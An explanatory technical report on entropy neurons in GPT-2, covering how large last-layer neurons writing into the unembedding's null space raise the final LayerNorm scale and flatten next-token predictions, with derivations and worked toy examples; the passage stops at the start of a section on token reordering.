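# Entropy neurons in language models: how they adjust confidence through the final LayerNorm and the unembedding null space

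## From the last layer to a next-token probability

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The model is confident when nearly all the probability is on one token, and unsure when it is spread thinly over thousands. Researchers have found a few units in the last layers, called entropy neurons, that change this spread while leaving the ranking of the tokens almost unchanged. These units work through the last few steps of arithmetic before the probabilities come out, so this section explains those steps first.

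GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because its dimensions are small. It has 12 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, an internal vector of 768 numbers for each token position, and 3,072 neurons in each layer (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*).

### The residual stream and the neurons that write to it

That vector of 768 numbers is the residual stream. It starts out as an embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token at that position. Each layer then adds two vectors to it. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other from an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on a single position at a time. No component overwrites what is already there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based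 Language Models*, accordingly write the final state as a plain sum:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\right)$$

In GPT-2 Small this is a sum of 25 vectors: the embedding, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

The MLP output is itself a sum, with one term for each neuron. A neuron here means one entry in the hidden layer of the MLP block. It has a vector of input weights, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$, and a vector of output weights, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$. The block first normalises the residual stream, takes its dot product with the input weights and adds a bias. It then passes the result through a nonlinear function, which in GPT-2 leaves large positive numbers roughly as they are and squashes large negative ones to almost nothing. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation, $n_i$. Finally the block multiplies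 the output weight vector by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream:

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i n_i\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}_{\text{out}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}$$

A neuron's activation varies from token to token, but its output weight vector is fixed after training. A single neuron can therefore push the residual stream along only one line, and the length of its output weight vector (its weight norm) sets how far each unit of activation pushes. In most layers, the effect of a push is hard to predict because later layers take the changed vector as input. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on the last MLP block because only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding lie between its neurons and the output.

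### The final LayerNorm

The first of the two steps is a normalisation. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed the operation as a way to stabilise and speed up training, and GPT-2 applies it to the residual stream before every block and once more at the end. For a vector of $d$ numbers it reads

$$\text{LN}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}-m(\mathbf{x})}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\mathbf{x})+\epsilon}}\odot\boldsymbol{\gamma}+\boldsymbol{\beta}$$

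LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the $d$ entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain (the entries of $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$) and adds a learned bias ($\boldsymbol{\beta}$). The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The constant $\epsilon$ only guards against division by a number close to zero, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives $10^{-6}$ as a typical value.

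The vector (5, 1, 5, 1) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so LayerNorm turns it into (1, −1, 1, −1) before applying the gain and bias. Doubling the input to (10, 2, 10, 2) also doubles the mean and standard deviation, so the output is the same. Ba and colleagues prove in general that rescaling a whole input doesn't change the output. Ferrando and colleagues describe this geometrically. The centring and division place every vector on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, about 27.7 for GPT-2 Small, so the next step receives a vector of the same length however long the residual stream has grown.

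The standard deviation in the denominator is a single number for each token position, shared by all 768 entries. We call it the LayerNorm scale and write it as $\sigma(\mathbf{x})$.

Many newer models, Llama 2 among them, use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}\odot\boldsymbol{\gamma}$$

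Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. They hypothesised that LayerNorm succeeds because of its rescaling and that the centring is dispensable. Across their experiments RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent, depending on the model. The two operations are identical, apart from the bias, for a vector whose mean is already zero. In many architectures, earlier layers can absorb the centring, so that RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm without changing any prediction. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) sets out the conditions for this. The two are similar for the purposes of this report because both divide the whole vector by one number computed from that vector.

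### Logits, entropy and loss

In the second step the model multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$. This matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, 50,257 rows of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, and the dot product of a row with the normalised vector is that token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\mathbf{z} = W_U\,\text{LN}(\mathbf{x}), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

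Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 would give the same probabilities, because adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^5$, which cancels in the division, so only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) writes this as an equation in which the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log probabilities.

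Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The three-token distribution has an entropy of 0.83 nats. If one token had all the probability, the entropy would be zero, and if each had a third, it would be $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The maximum for GPT-2's full vocabulary is $\ln 50{,}257$, about 10.8. These studies treat high entropy as low confidence. Stolfo and colleagues concede that entropy is a rough proxy and that they have no precise definition of confidence to compare it with.

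The cross-entropy loss for a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so unlike entropy, it depends on the text as well as the prediction. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first token follows and 2.41 if the third does. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a very large body of text.

Temperature links the two quantities. It is a number $T$ that a person running the model can divide all the logits by before the softmax. A temperature above one pulls the logits closer together and flattens the distribution, while a temperature below one sharpens it. Any positive $T$ keeps the tokens in the same order. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the figures are as follows.

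| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy | Loss if the first token follows | Loss if the third token follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 4.14 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 1.68 |

Raising the probability of the top-ranked token lowers the loss a little when that token is correct and raises it a lot when it is not, so the effect on the average loss depends on how often the token is correct. If the three tokens follow texts of this kind 66.5, 24.5 and 9 per cent of the time, the average loss is 0.83 at temperature 1, compared with 0.99 for the sharpened prediction and 0.89 for the flattened one. Cross-entropy training therefore penalises both too much and too little confidence, even when the tokens are ranked perfectly, and a model that learns to adjust its confidence can reduce its loss.

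### What weight decay says about large weights

Most of the evidence about entropy neurons starts from the size of their weights, and the argument depends on how models are trained. Developers usually train with weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. In its textbook form, weight decay adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Gurnee and colleagues compute a neuron's share of that penalty as $\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\|^2+\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\|^2$. Because the lengths are squared, an output vector of length 4 adds four times as much to the penalty as one of length 2.

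Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed percentage at each training step, so a weight that did nothing to reduce the loss would approach zero. If an output weight vector is still long at the end of training, the most likely reason is that updates kept lengthening it because that improved the model's predictions. A long output vector is therefore probably useful to the model.

A large norm suggests that a neuron is probably useful to the model, but it doesn't show what the neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues examined the neurons with the largest norms in a GPT-2 Medium model, hoping to find interesting ones, but most responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. They set these aside as relatively uninteresting, though the neurons could still be useful to the model.

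### Reading a neuron's effect, and removing it

Direct logit attribution is the quickest way to see what a neuron does to a prediction. The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so multiplying one term of the sum by the unembedding matrix gives that term's contribution to each logit. For a neuron this is the product $W_U\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$, a list of 50,257 numbers that one can compute from the weights without running the model. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents the method as an extension of the logit lens, an older technique that applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the model. The results are often easy to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues found one neuron that raises the logits of years between 1700 and 2050, and another that lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening bracket.

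Direct logit attribution leaves out any effect a neuron has through the LayerNorm scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) justifies the method on the ground that the final logit is a linear function of the summed layer outputs. This is true only if the scale is fixed, because a standard deviation is not a linear function of its input. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the usual workaround, which is to treat the standard deviation as a constant. This doesn't change the model's output on a given input, but it excludes the neuron's effect on the standard deviation, which LayerNorm computes from a vector that includes the neuron's own contribution.

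Mean ablation is slower and makes fewer assumptions. The experimenter runs the model on text, replaces one neuron's activation by its average $\bar{n}_i$ over a dataset, and lets the remaining steps proceed. For a neuron in the last layer, the residual stream changes to

$$\mathbf{x}^{-i} = \mathbf{x} + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}_{\text{out}}$$

If the neuron averages 0.5 and has an activation of 4 on this token, the ablation removes 3.5 times its output vector. The resulting change in loss or entropy measures the effect of the neuron's departure from its average. Setting the activation to zero would also remove the neuron's average contribution. A neuron that sits near 2 on every token supplies a constant offset that the rest of the model depends on, so removing it would do damage unrelated to the text. Ablating one neuron can also understate the importance of its function if other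 neurons perform the same one, and Gurnee and colleagues note that such redundancy complicates ablation studies generally.

### Tidying the weights before measuring them

Gurnee and colleagues and Stolfo and colleagues both rewrite the model's weights before analysing them, without changing any predicted probability. They fold the LayerNorm gain into the matrix that comes next, because multiplying column $j$ of $W_U$ by $\gamma_j$ in advance has the same effect as multiplying entry $j$ of the vector by $\gamma_j$ and then applying $W_U$. They centre the unembedding matrix by subtracting from each column its mean over the vocabulary, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount and so doesn't change the softmax output. They also centre each neuron's output weights, because LayerNorm would subtract the mean anyway. Centring these weights can change the predictions of a model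 with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. After these changes, a large overlap between a neuron's output vector and some row of $W_U$ reflects an effect on the prediction, whereas before it could have come from components that cancel.

With the weights in this form the whole route from the residual stream to the logits fits on one line:

$$\mathbf{z} = \frac{W_U\,\mathbf{x}}{\sigma(\mathbf{x})} + \mathbf{c}$$

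Here $\mathbf{c}$ is a fixed bias for each token, left over from $\boldsymbol{\beta}$. After folding, the only part of the LayerNorm that still depends on the input is the factor $1/\sigma(\mathbf{x})$, one number per position. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) makes the same observation about every place where a model reads its residual stream through a LayerNorm.

Raising the temperature lowers a model's confidence without changing its first choice. A neuron seems poorly suited to do the same through its direct effect on the logits. That effect is always $W_U\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ times the neuron's activation, so a positive activation raises the same tokens and lowers the same tokens in every context. If it flattens the prediction by lowering "Paris" where "Paris" leads, then where "Paris" is the runner-up, the same push could sharpen the prediction or put another token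 on top.

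## The discovery of large neurons with almost no direct effect on the logits

A neuron could avoid this problem if it had almost no direct effect on any logit and acted on the LayerNorm scale instead. Two research groups found such neurons while looking for other things. The first group suspected that the neurons only added a constant.

### Always-active neurons in GPT-2 Medium

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) built a tool that draws a single run of a GPT model as a graph. Each node represents a vector inside the model or a small group of neurons, and is labeled with the token that the logit lens ranks highest for it. While browsing these graphs, they noticed that some MLP neurons were active in every one.

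To check this, they ran GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, on 100 short factual prompts that it completes correctly, such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one neuron was among the layer's 100 most active more than 85 per cent of the time. A neuron picked at random would be in the top 100 about 2.4 per cent of the time.

Katz and Belinkov applied the logit lens to these neurons' output vectors and got distributions closer to uniform than those of typical neurons, even though the vectors were exceptionally long and might be expected to strongly promote particular tokens. In each layer, at least one of the neurons favoured function words such as "the", which are wrong answers to all of the prompts. Katz and Belinkov concluded that the neurons probably have little effect on the final probabilities. They named them regularization neurons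 and guessed that the neurons add something like a constant bias to the residual stream.

They describe these near-uniform distributions as having high entropy. This entropy comes from reading a neuron's own output vector as if it were the whole residual stream. They didn't measure how the neurons change the entropy of the model's prediction. The logit lens also passes each vector through the final LayerNorm, which removes its length, so the near-uniform result depends only on the vector's direction.

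One of Katz and Belinkov's observations suggests that the neurons matter more than the logit lens implies. In layer 19, three entries of the neurons' output vectors were far larger than the rest. Katz and Belinkov connect these to "rogue dimensions", a few entries of the residual stream with unusually large values. Earlier studies had found that removing these dimensions makes a model perform much worse.

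The guess about a constant bias remained untested. A neuron adds a constant only if its activation is constant, but a neuron's activation can vary a good deal even if it is among the most active on every prompt. The prompts were all of one kind, and the model got all of them right, so they offered little chance to see whether the activations change when the model is unsure. Katz and Belinkov acknowledge that they used no causal methods, such as changing a neuron's activation to see how the output changes.

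### The search across five random seeds

Gurnee and colleagues independently rediscovered neurons of this type while studying whether different training runs produce the same neurons. They used replications of GPT-2 from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which trained the Small and Medium architectures from five random seeds each. A seed determines a model's initial random weights. The letters a to e distinguish the five versions of each size, so GPT2-medium-a is the first Medium model.

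Neuron numbers from these models don't match those in OpenAI's GPT-2. A neuron's number is only its position in the layer, and shuffling a layer's neurons along with their weights wouldn't change what the model computes. Models trained from different starting weights therefore have unrelated neurons at the same position. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT2-medium-a is unrelated to neuron 945 in the last layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium, which Katz and Belinkov examined. Stolfo and colleagues also use OpenAI's GPT-2, so their neuron numbers refer to a different set of weights again.

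Gurnee and colleagues first ran the models on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, looked for the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most closely. They then subtracted the correlation they got after randomly mixing the neurons in a layer, to allow for matches that would turn up anyway. They called a neuron universal if its average excess correlation was above 0.5, and 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium-a met this threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) later followed such neurons through the training of GPT-2 Small and found that over 80 per cent remained universal from one checkpoint to the next.

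They found the entropy neurons in a second part of the study rather than through this search. In that part, they set aside the inputs that activate a neuron and used its weights to work out how it affects the rest of the model. They compare neurons that are best understood this way to motor neurons in an animal. When they looked through the neurons with the largest weight norms, the one with the 15th largest stood out because it had almost no direct effect on the logits.

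### LogitVar

To measure how small a neuron's direct effect is, they take the variance of $W_U\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ over the vocabulary. Stolfo and colleagues adopt the same heuristic and define a normalised version, LogitVar. If $\mathbf{u}_v$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $v$, then

$$\text{LogitVar}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}) = \text{Var}_v\left(\frac{\mathbf{u}_v\cdot\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}}{\|\mathbf{u}_v\|\,\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\|}\right)$$

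The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the neuron's output vector and the token's row. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes LogitVar depend on the neuron's direction and not on its weight norm.

The measure uses variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. For example, a vocabulary might have five tokens whose unembedding rows all have length 1. Neuron A raises the first token's logit and leaves the others unchanged, while neuron B adds nearly the same amount to all five logits and has an output vector twice as long as neuron A's. In this example, all five tokens start with a probability of 0.2, each neuron in turn has an activation of 1, and the LayerNorm scale stays at 1.

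| | Weight norm | Cosine with each token's row | LogitVar | New probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 0.50, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0.405 |
| Neuron B | 4 | 0.11, 0.10, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.00004 | 0.208 |

The average cosine is 0.10 for both neurons, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The variance is a thousand times larger for neuron A, which doubles the probability of the first token. Neuron B adds between 0.36 and 0.44 to every logit, and nearly all of that cancels in the softmax.

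Both groups centre the unembedding matrix, which removes the shared 0.40 in advance. This leaves neuron B with an effect of +0.04 on one token, −0.04 on another and zero on the rest. In a centred model, a neuron with very low LogitVar therefore has an output vector almost at right angles to every token's row in the unembedding matrix.

Values in a real model are much smaller than in this example. A random direction in the 1,024 dimensions of GPT-2 Medium typically has a cosine of about ±0.03 with any given row, so the average LogitVar is no more than about 0.001. A neuron stands out only if its LogitVar is well below that.

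Low LogitVar alone doesn't make a neuron interesting, since an unused neuron could have it. A high weight norm makes it unlikely that the neuron is unused, so a neuron with both properties is probably useful in some way other than its direct effect on the logits.

### Neuron L23.945

The 15th largest neuron in GPT2-medium-a is L23.945, neuron 945 in layer 23, which is the last layer when numbering from zero. Gurnee and colleagues found that its effect on the logits had the lowest variance of any neuron in the model. The neurons at the other extreme, which they call partition neurons, split the vocabulary in two. One of these raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of tokens that don't.

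L23.945 is in the last layer, so no later attention head or MLP block can use its output, and that output has almost no direct effect on the logits through the unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues therefore proposed that the neuron, which they named an entropy neuron, works through the LayerNorm. A large activation adds a long vector to the residual stream, which raises the LayerNorm scale. Dividing by this larger scale brings all the logits closer together, as a higher temperature would.

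### Fixing the activation

They tested this proposal by running the model on text with the neuron's activation fixed at increasingly large values, recording four quantities each time. For comparison, they did the same to 20 neurons drawn at random from the last two layers, excluding any with a weight norm in the top tenth or a logit variance in the bottom tenth.

The proposal requires neuron L23.945 to change the LayerNorm scale. In the most direct test of this, the scale rose steeply as the neuron's activation increased.

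The rank of the token that came next in the text hardly changed. This agrees with the low logit variance, since a neuron with a strong direct effect would have changed the ranking of some tokens.

The average entropy of the prediction rose greatly, so the model became less confident while its ranking of possible next tokens stayed roughly the same. Stolfo and colleagues note that raising an entropy neuron's activation changes the entropy more than raising a random neuron's activation does.

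Increasing the neuron's activation could raise or lower the loss. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to how well calibrated the model already was. As with temperature, flattening the prediction helps only where the model was overconfident. The intervention shows that the neuron can change the model's confidence, but the loss curve alone can't show that the model benefits from the neuron, because the experimenters set the same activation on every token. To benefit, the model would have to raise the activation mainly where it would otherwise be overconfident.

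The choice of controls also limits the comparison. Gurnee and colleagues excluded both large norms and low logit variances, so their controls differ from L23.945 in both respects. The results show convincingly that L23.945 is unlike an ordinary late neuron, but they don't separate the effect of its output vector's length from that of its direction. A control neuron with an equally long output vector and an ordinary logit variance would have helped. Such a neuron would probably raise the LayerNorm scale too, but also reorder the tokens.

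### A neuron that does the opposite

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with the reverse effect, L22.2882, one layer earlier. Its output vector has a cosine of −0.886 with that of L23.945, an angle of about 152 degrees. Two unrelated directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so this opposition is very unlikely to be an accident. L22.2882 also has a high weight norm.

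When they repeated the intervention on L22.2882, raising its activation lowered the LayerNorm scale and reduced the average entropy, so they call it an anti-entropy neuron. Adding a vector can shorten the residual stream only if the stream already has a component in the opposite direction. The stream must therefore usually have a component roughly in the direction that L23.945 writes in, which L22.2882 partly cancels. The evidence for L22.2882 is slightly less direct than for L23.945, because the output of L22.2882 passes through the attention and MLP blocks of layer 23 before it reaches the final LayerNorm.

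Based on this pair, Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the model may maintain one or more "global uncertainty directions", and that different neurons push either way along them to adjust its overall confidence. This would also explain why the model has two such neurons. Neuron activations in GPT-2 are never more than slightly negative, so a single neuron can push strongly only one way.

They repeated the experiments in GPT2-small-a and found an even more pronounced pair of opposed neurons, with the same pattern in all four measurements, so the effect isn't limited to one set of weights or one model size. However, both models are the "a" version of their size, so the repeat doesn't establish that every seed produces such a pair. As far as they knew, this was the first documented mechanism for representing uncertainty in a language model.

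### What the intervention left open

Gurnee and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't necessarily imply that the model uses these neurons as a general way of raising entropy. Holding a neuron at a chosen activation shows what it can do, but on ordinary text the neuron might seldom reach that activation, or might reach it for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

They also saw cases in which increasing the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, which they took as a sign that the mechanism may be more complicated. At some positions, the residual stream may have a component opposite to the neuron's direction, so that increasing the activation would at first shorten the residual stream rather than lengthen it as it usually does. They didn't test this. The neuron's small direct effect on the logits might also matter when two tokens are nearly tied.

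The constant-bias idea also remained possible. A neuron that raises the entropy when an experimenter turns it up could still have nearly the same activation on every token of ordinary text. It would then add a roughly constant vector, as Katz and Belinkov had guessed. Deciding between the two accounts requires measuring how the activation varies on real text and how that variation affects the predictions. Stolfo and colleagues point out that nobody had yet done this, and that it was also unclear how a neuron could write such a long vector with so little effect on the logits.

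## How a longer residual vector flattens the prediction

Gurnee et al. and Stolfo et al. explain in words how a larger LayerNorm scale squeezes the logits together, but they don't write out the algebra linking a neuron's activation to the entropy of the prediction. That algebra follows from the LayerNorm formula in a few lines and also shows when the mechanism should weaken or reverse. The derivation and small numerical examples below are not from either paper.

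### From a longer vector to smaller logits

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the final residual stream at one token position, leaving out the neuron's own contribution. The neuron has activation $a$ and output weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, so it adds $a\mathbf{w}$. Both vectors are centred, meaning that the entries of each average to zero. Suppose for now that the unembedding matrix ignores $\mathbf{w}$ completely, so that $W_U\mathbf{w}=0$. Then

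$$W_U(\mathbf{x}+a\mathbf{w}) = W_U\mathbf{x} + a\,W_U\mathbf{w} = W_U\mathbf{x}$$

Before the division, then, the neuron makes no difference to any token. But it does change the number that LayerNorm divides by, which is the standard deviation of the entries. The variance of a sum has three terms:

$$\text{Var}(\mathbf{x}+a\mathbf{w}) = \text{Var}(\mathbf{x}) + 2a\,\text{Cov}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{w}) + a^2\,\text{Var}(\mathbf{w})$$

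The variances and the covariance are computed over the entries of the vectors (768 in GPT-2 Small). For a centred vector of $d$ entries, the variance is the squared length divided by $d$, so the LayerNorm scale is the length of the residual stream divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The covariance is zero if the two vectors are at right angles, positive if the stream already points partly along $\mathbf{w}$, and negative if it points partly the other way.

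Write $b$ for the old scale divided by the new one, and $\mathbf{s}=W_U\mathbf{x}/\sigma(\mathbf{x})$ for the part of the logits that depends on the input. The logits with the neuron included are

$$\mathbf{z} = b\,\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{c}, \qquad b = \frac{\sigma(\mathbf{x})}{\sigma(\mathbf{x}+a\mathbf{w})}$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is the fixed bias left over from LayerNorm. If $\mathbf{c}$ is zero, the neuron does exactly what a temperature of $1/b$ would do. The difference is that a person usually sets one temperature for a whole text, while a neuron's activation can change at every token.

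A toy model with a four-entry residual vector and a three-token vocabulary shows all of this. Its unembedding rows are (2, −2, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), and the neuron's output vector is (1, 1, −1, −1), which is at right angles to every row.

| | Neuron off | Neuron at activation 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (2.73, 0.73, −0.73, −2.73) |
| LayerNorm scale | 1 | 2 |
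| Logits | 4, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.44 | 0.83 |

Every entry of the residual stream changes, but the unembedding uses only the difference between the first two entries, which stays at 2. LayerNorm divides this difference by a scale that has doubled, so the logits halve. The order of the tokens stays the same, and the entropy nearly doubles.

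LayerNorm always outputs a vector of the same length. When the neuron adds a component in the unembedding's null space, that component takes up part of the fixed length, so the components that distinguish one token from another shrink.

### Why the entropy rises

The entropy rose in the toy model, and it has to rise in general as long as $\mathbf{c}$ is zero. The probabilities are then proportional to $e^{bs_v}$. If $Z$ is the sum of these exponentials over the vocabulary, the entropy is

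$$H = \ln Z - b\,\mathbb{E}_p[s]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p[s]$ is the average of $s$ over the tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities. When $b$ changes, $\ln Z$ changes at the rate $\mathbb{E}_p[s]$, and $\mathbb{E}_p[s]$ itself changes at the rate $\text{Var}_p(s)$, the variance under the same weighting. The two averages cancel, leaving

$$\frac{dH}{db} = -b\,\text{Var}_p(s)$$

A variance can't be negative and $b$ is positive, so the entropy falls whenever the logits are scaled up and rises whenever they are scaled down. The only exception is when all the logits are equal, because the prediction is then already as flat as possible. LogitVar is an unrelated variance that describes a neuron's output vector and weights every token in the vocabulary equally.

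The formula also gives the size of the effect. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the variance is 0.42, so shrinking the logits by 10 per cent should raise the entropy by about 0.042 nats. Calculating the two entropies directly gives the same figure.

The same change of scale can affect one prediction much more than another. If the logits are 10, 10 and 0, two tokens share almost all the probability and the variance is close to zero. Doubling the scale then raises the entropy by only 0.02 nats, compared with 0.39 in the toy model. An entropy neuron can barely change the entropy of a near-tie between two tokens, or of a prediction that is already certain. The change in entropy from ablating a neuron therefore depends on the text as well as the neuron.

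### How long the push has to be

If the neuron's output $a\mathbf{w}$ is at right angles to the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$, the covariance is zero and, by Pythagoras, the scale grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+r^2}$, where $r$ is the length of $a\mathbf{w}$ divided by the length of $\mathbf{x}$. An output a tenth as long as the stream raises the scale by 0.5 per cent, and an output as long as the stream raises it by 41 per cent. Doubling the scale, as in the toy model, takes an output 1.73 times as long as the stream. For small outputs the increase is about $r^2/2$, so halving the output's length cuts the increase to a quarter.

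We have good reason to expect entropy neurons to have long output vectors. A neuron that raises one token's logit directly has an effect proportional to the size of its output. But a neuron that acts through the LayerNorm scale, by writing at a right angle to the residual stream, has almost no effect until its output is a sizeable fraction of the stream's length.

Neurons raise the scale more when they push in the same direction. Ten neurons that each push a tenth of the stream's length in one direction add up to $r=1$ and raise the scale by 41 per cent. If their directions were at right angles to each other, they would raise it by only 5 per cent. This fits the suggestion by Gurnee and colleagues that a model may have one or a few global uncertainty directions, though it doesn't show that any model has them.

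How much a neuron flattens the prediction depends on its weight norm, its activation and the length of the residual stream. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) looked for entropy neurons in five models without requiring a high weight norm. In Llama-3-8B, the last-layer neurons that write mostly into directions the unembedding ignores have lower weight norms than the other neurons in the layer. These neurons could still flatten the prediction, despite the apparent conflict with the argument from weight decay. A shorter weight vector with a larger activation gives the same push, and a short push can be enough if the stream already has a component along it. The paper doesn't report how long these pushes are compared with the stream, so it is unclear whether either explanation applies.

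The length of the stream also varies with position. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position of a text is typically close to ten times as long as those at other positions. If this difference lasted as far as the final LayerNorm, a given push at right angles to the stream would raise the scale about a hundred times less at the first position than elsewhere.

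Anything a model adds to its residual stream changes the scale to some extent, so this effect is not unique to entropy neurons. Baroni and colleagues calculated the effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small on the logit of the correct token, once with the scale held fixed and once with the scale recomputed after removing the head's output. On average, the two results differed by 49 per cent of the size of the recomputed effect. Ordinary components therefore also act through the scale, and entropy neurons are unusual mainly because they have so little other effect.

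### When a push shortens the residual stream

The middle term of the variance formula disappears only at a right angle. If $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle between the stream and the push, the scale changes by a factor of

$$\frac{\sigma(\mathbf{x}+a\mathbf{w})}{\sigma(\mathbf{x})} = \sqrt{1+2\kappa r+r^2}$$

The table gives the change in the scale for three cosines, chosen for illustration.

| Length of push relative to stream | Cosine −0.5 | Cosine 0 | Cosine 0.5 |
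|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.6% | +0.5% | +5.4% |
| 0.5 | −13.4% | +11.8% | +32.3% |
| 1 | 0% | +41.4% | +73.2% |
| 2 | +73.2% | +123.6% | +164.6% |

The top row shows that when a standing component gives a cosine of 0.5, a push of 0.1 raises the scale about ten times as much as it does at a right angle, because the effect of a small push is then roughly proportional to $r$ rather than $r^2$.

The neuron can supply this standing component itself. If its activation averages 2 and rises to 3 on some token, the extra $\mathbf{w}$ is added to a residual stream that already contains $2\mathbf{w}$. The constant bias that Katz and Belinkov suspected may therefore be compatible with adjusting confidence. A roughly constant vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores would leave the token ranking unchanged and make the scale more sensitive to small variations in activation. None of these studies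 tests this conjecture.

With a negative cosine, the push at first cancels part of the stream and the scale falls. At a cosine of −0.5, it reaches its lowest point when the push is half as long as the stream, because the whole component along $\mathbf{w}$ has then gone. The scale is 13.4 per cent lower at this point and the logits are 15.5 per cent larger, which would reduce the entropy of the 2, 1, 0 example from 0.83 to 0.77 nats. Pushing harder lengthens the stream again. In general, the turning point comes at the activation

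$$a^* = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{w})}{\text{Var}(\mathbf{w})}$$

A neuron of this kind can flatten a prediction as far as its activation allows, but it can sharpen one only by cancelling part of the existing residual vector. This could be tested on L22.2882, the anti-entropy neuron in GPT2-medium-a, which should start to raise the LayerNorm scale at a high enough activation.

The sign of the effect thus depends on the residual stream as well as on the neuron. This could explain the cases that puzzled Gurnee and colleagues, in which a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered the entropy. If so, the covariance at those positions should be negative and the activation should still be below $a^*$. One could check this by recording both.

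Stolfo and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model passages that appear twice in a row, and during the second copy they capped one neuron's activation at its average from the first. For neurons 11.584 and 11.2123, the cap slightly raised the entropy. A cap can only lower an activation, so the neurons' extra activation must have been making the model slightly more confident. Both are among the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues selected, so an entropy neuron doesn't always raise entropy.

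A neuron in GPT-2 can push strongly in only one direction, but neurons in some other models can push strongly in both. Tighidet and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B use a different activation function, SwiGLU, in which the activation is a product of two numbers and can be strongly negative. A single neuron in these models could therefore lengthen the residual vector on one token and shorten it on the next.

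### Where the order of the tokens can change

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The derivation of this uniform scaling assumes that $\mathbf{c}$ is zero and that the unembedding maps $\mathbf{w}$ to zero, and neither is exactly true of GPT-2.

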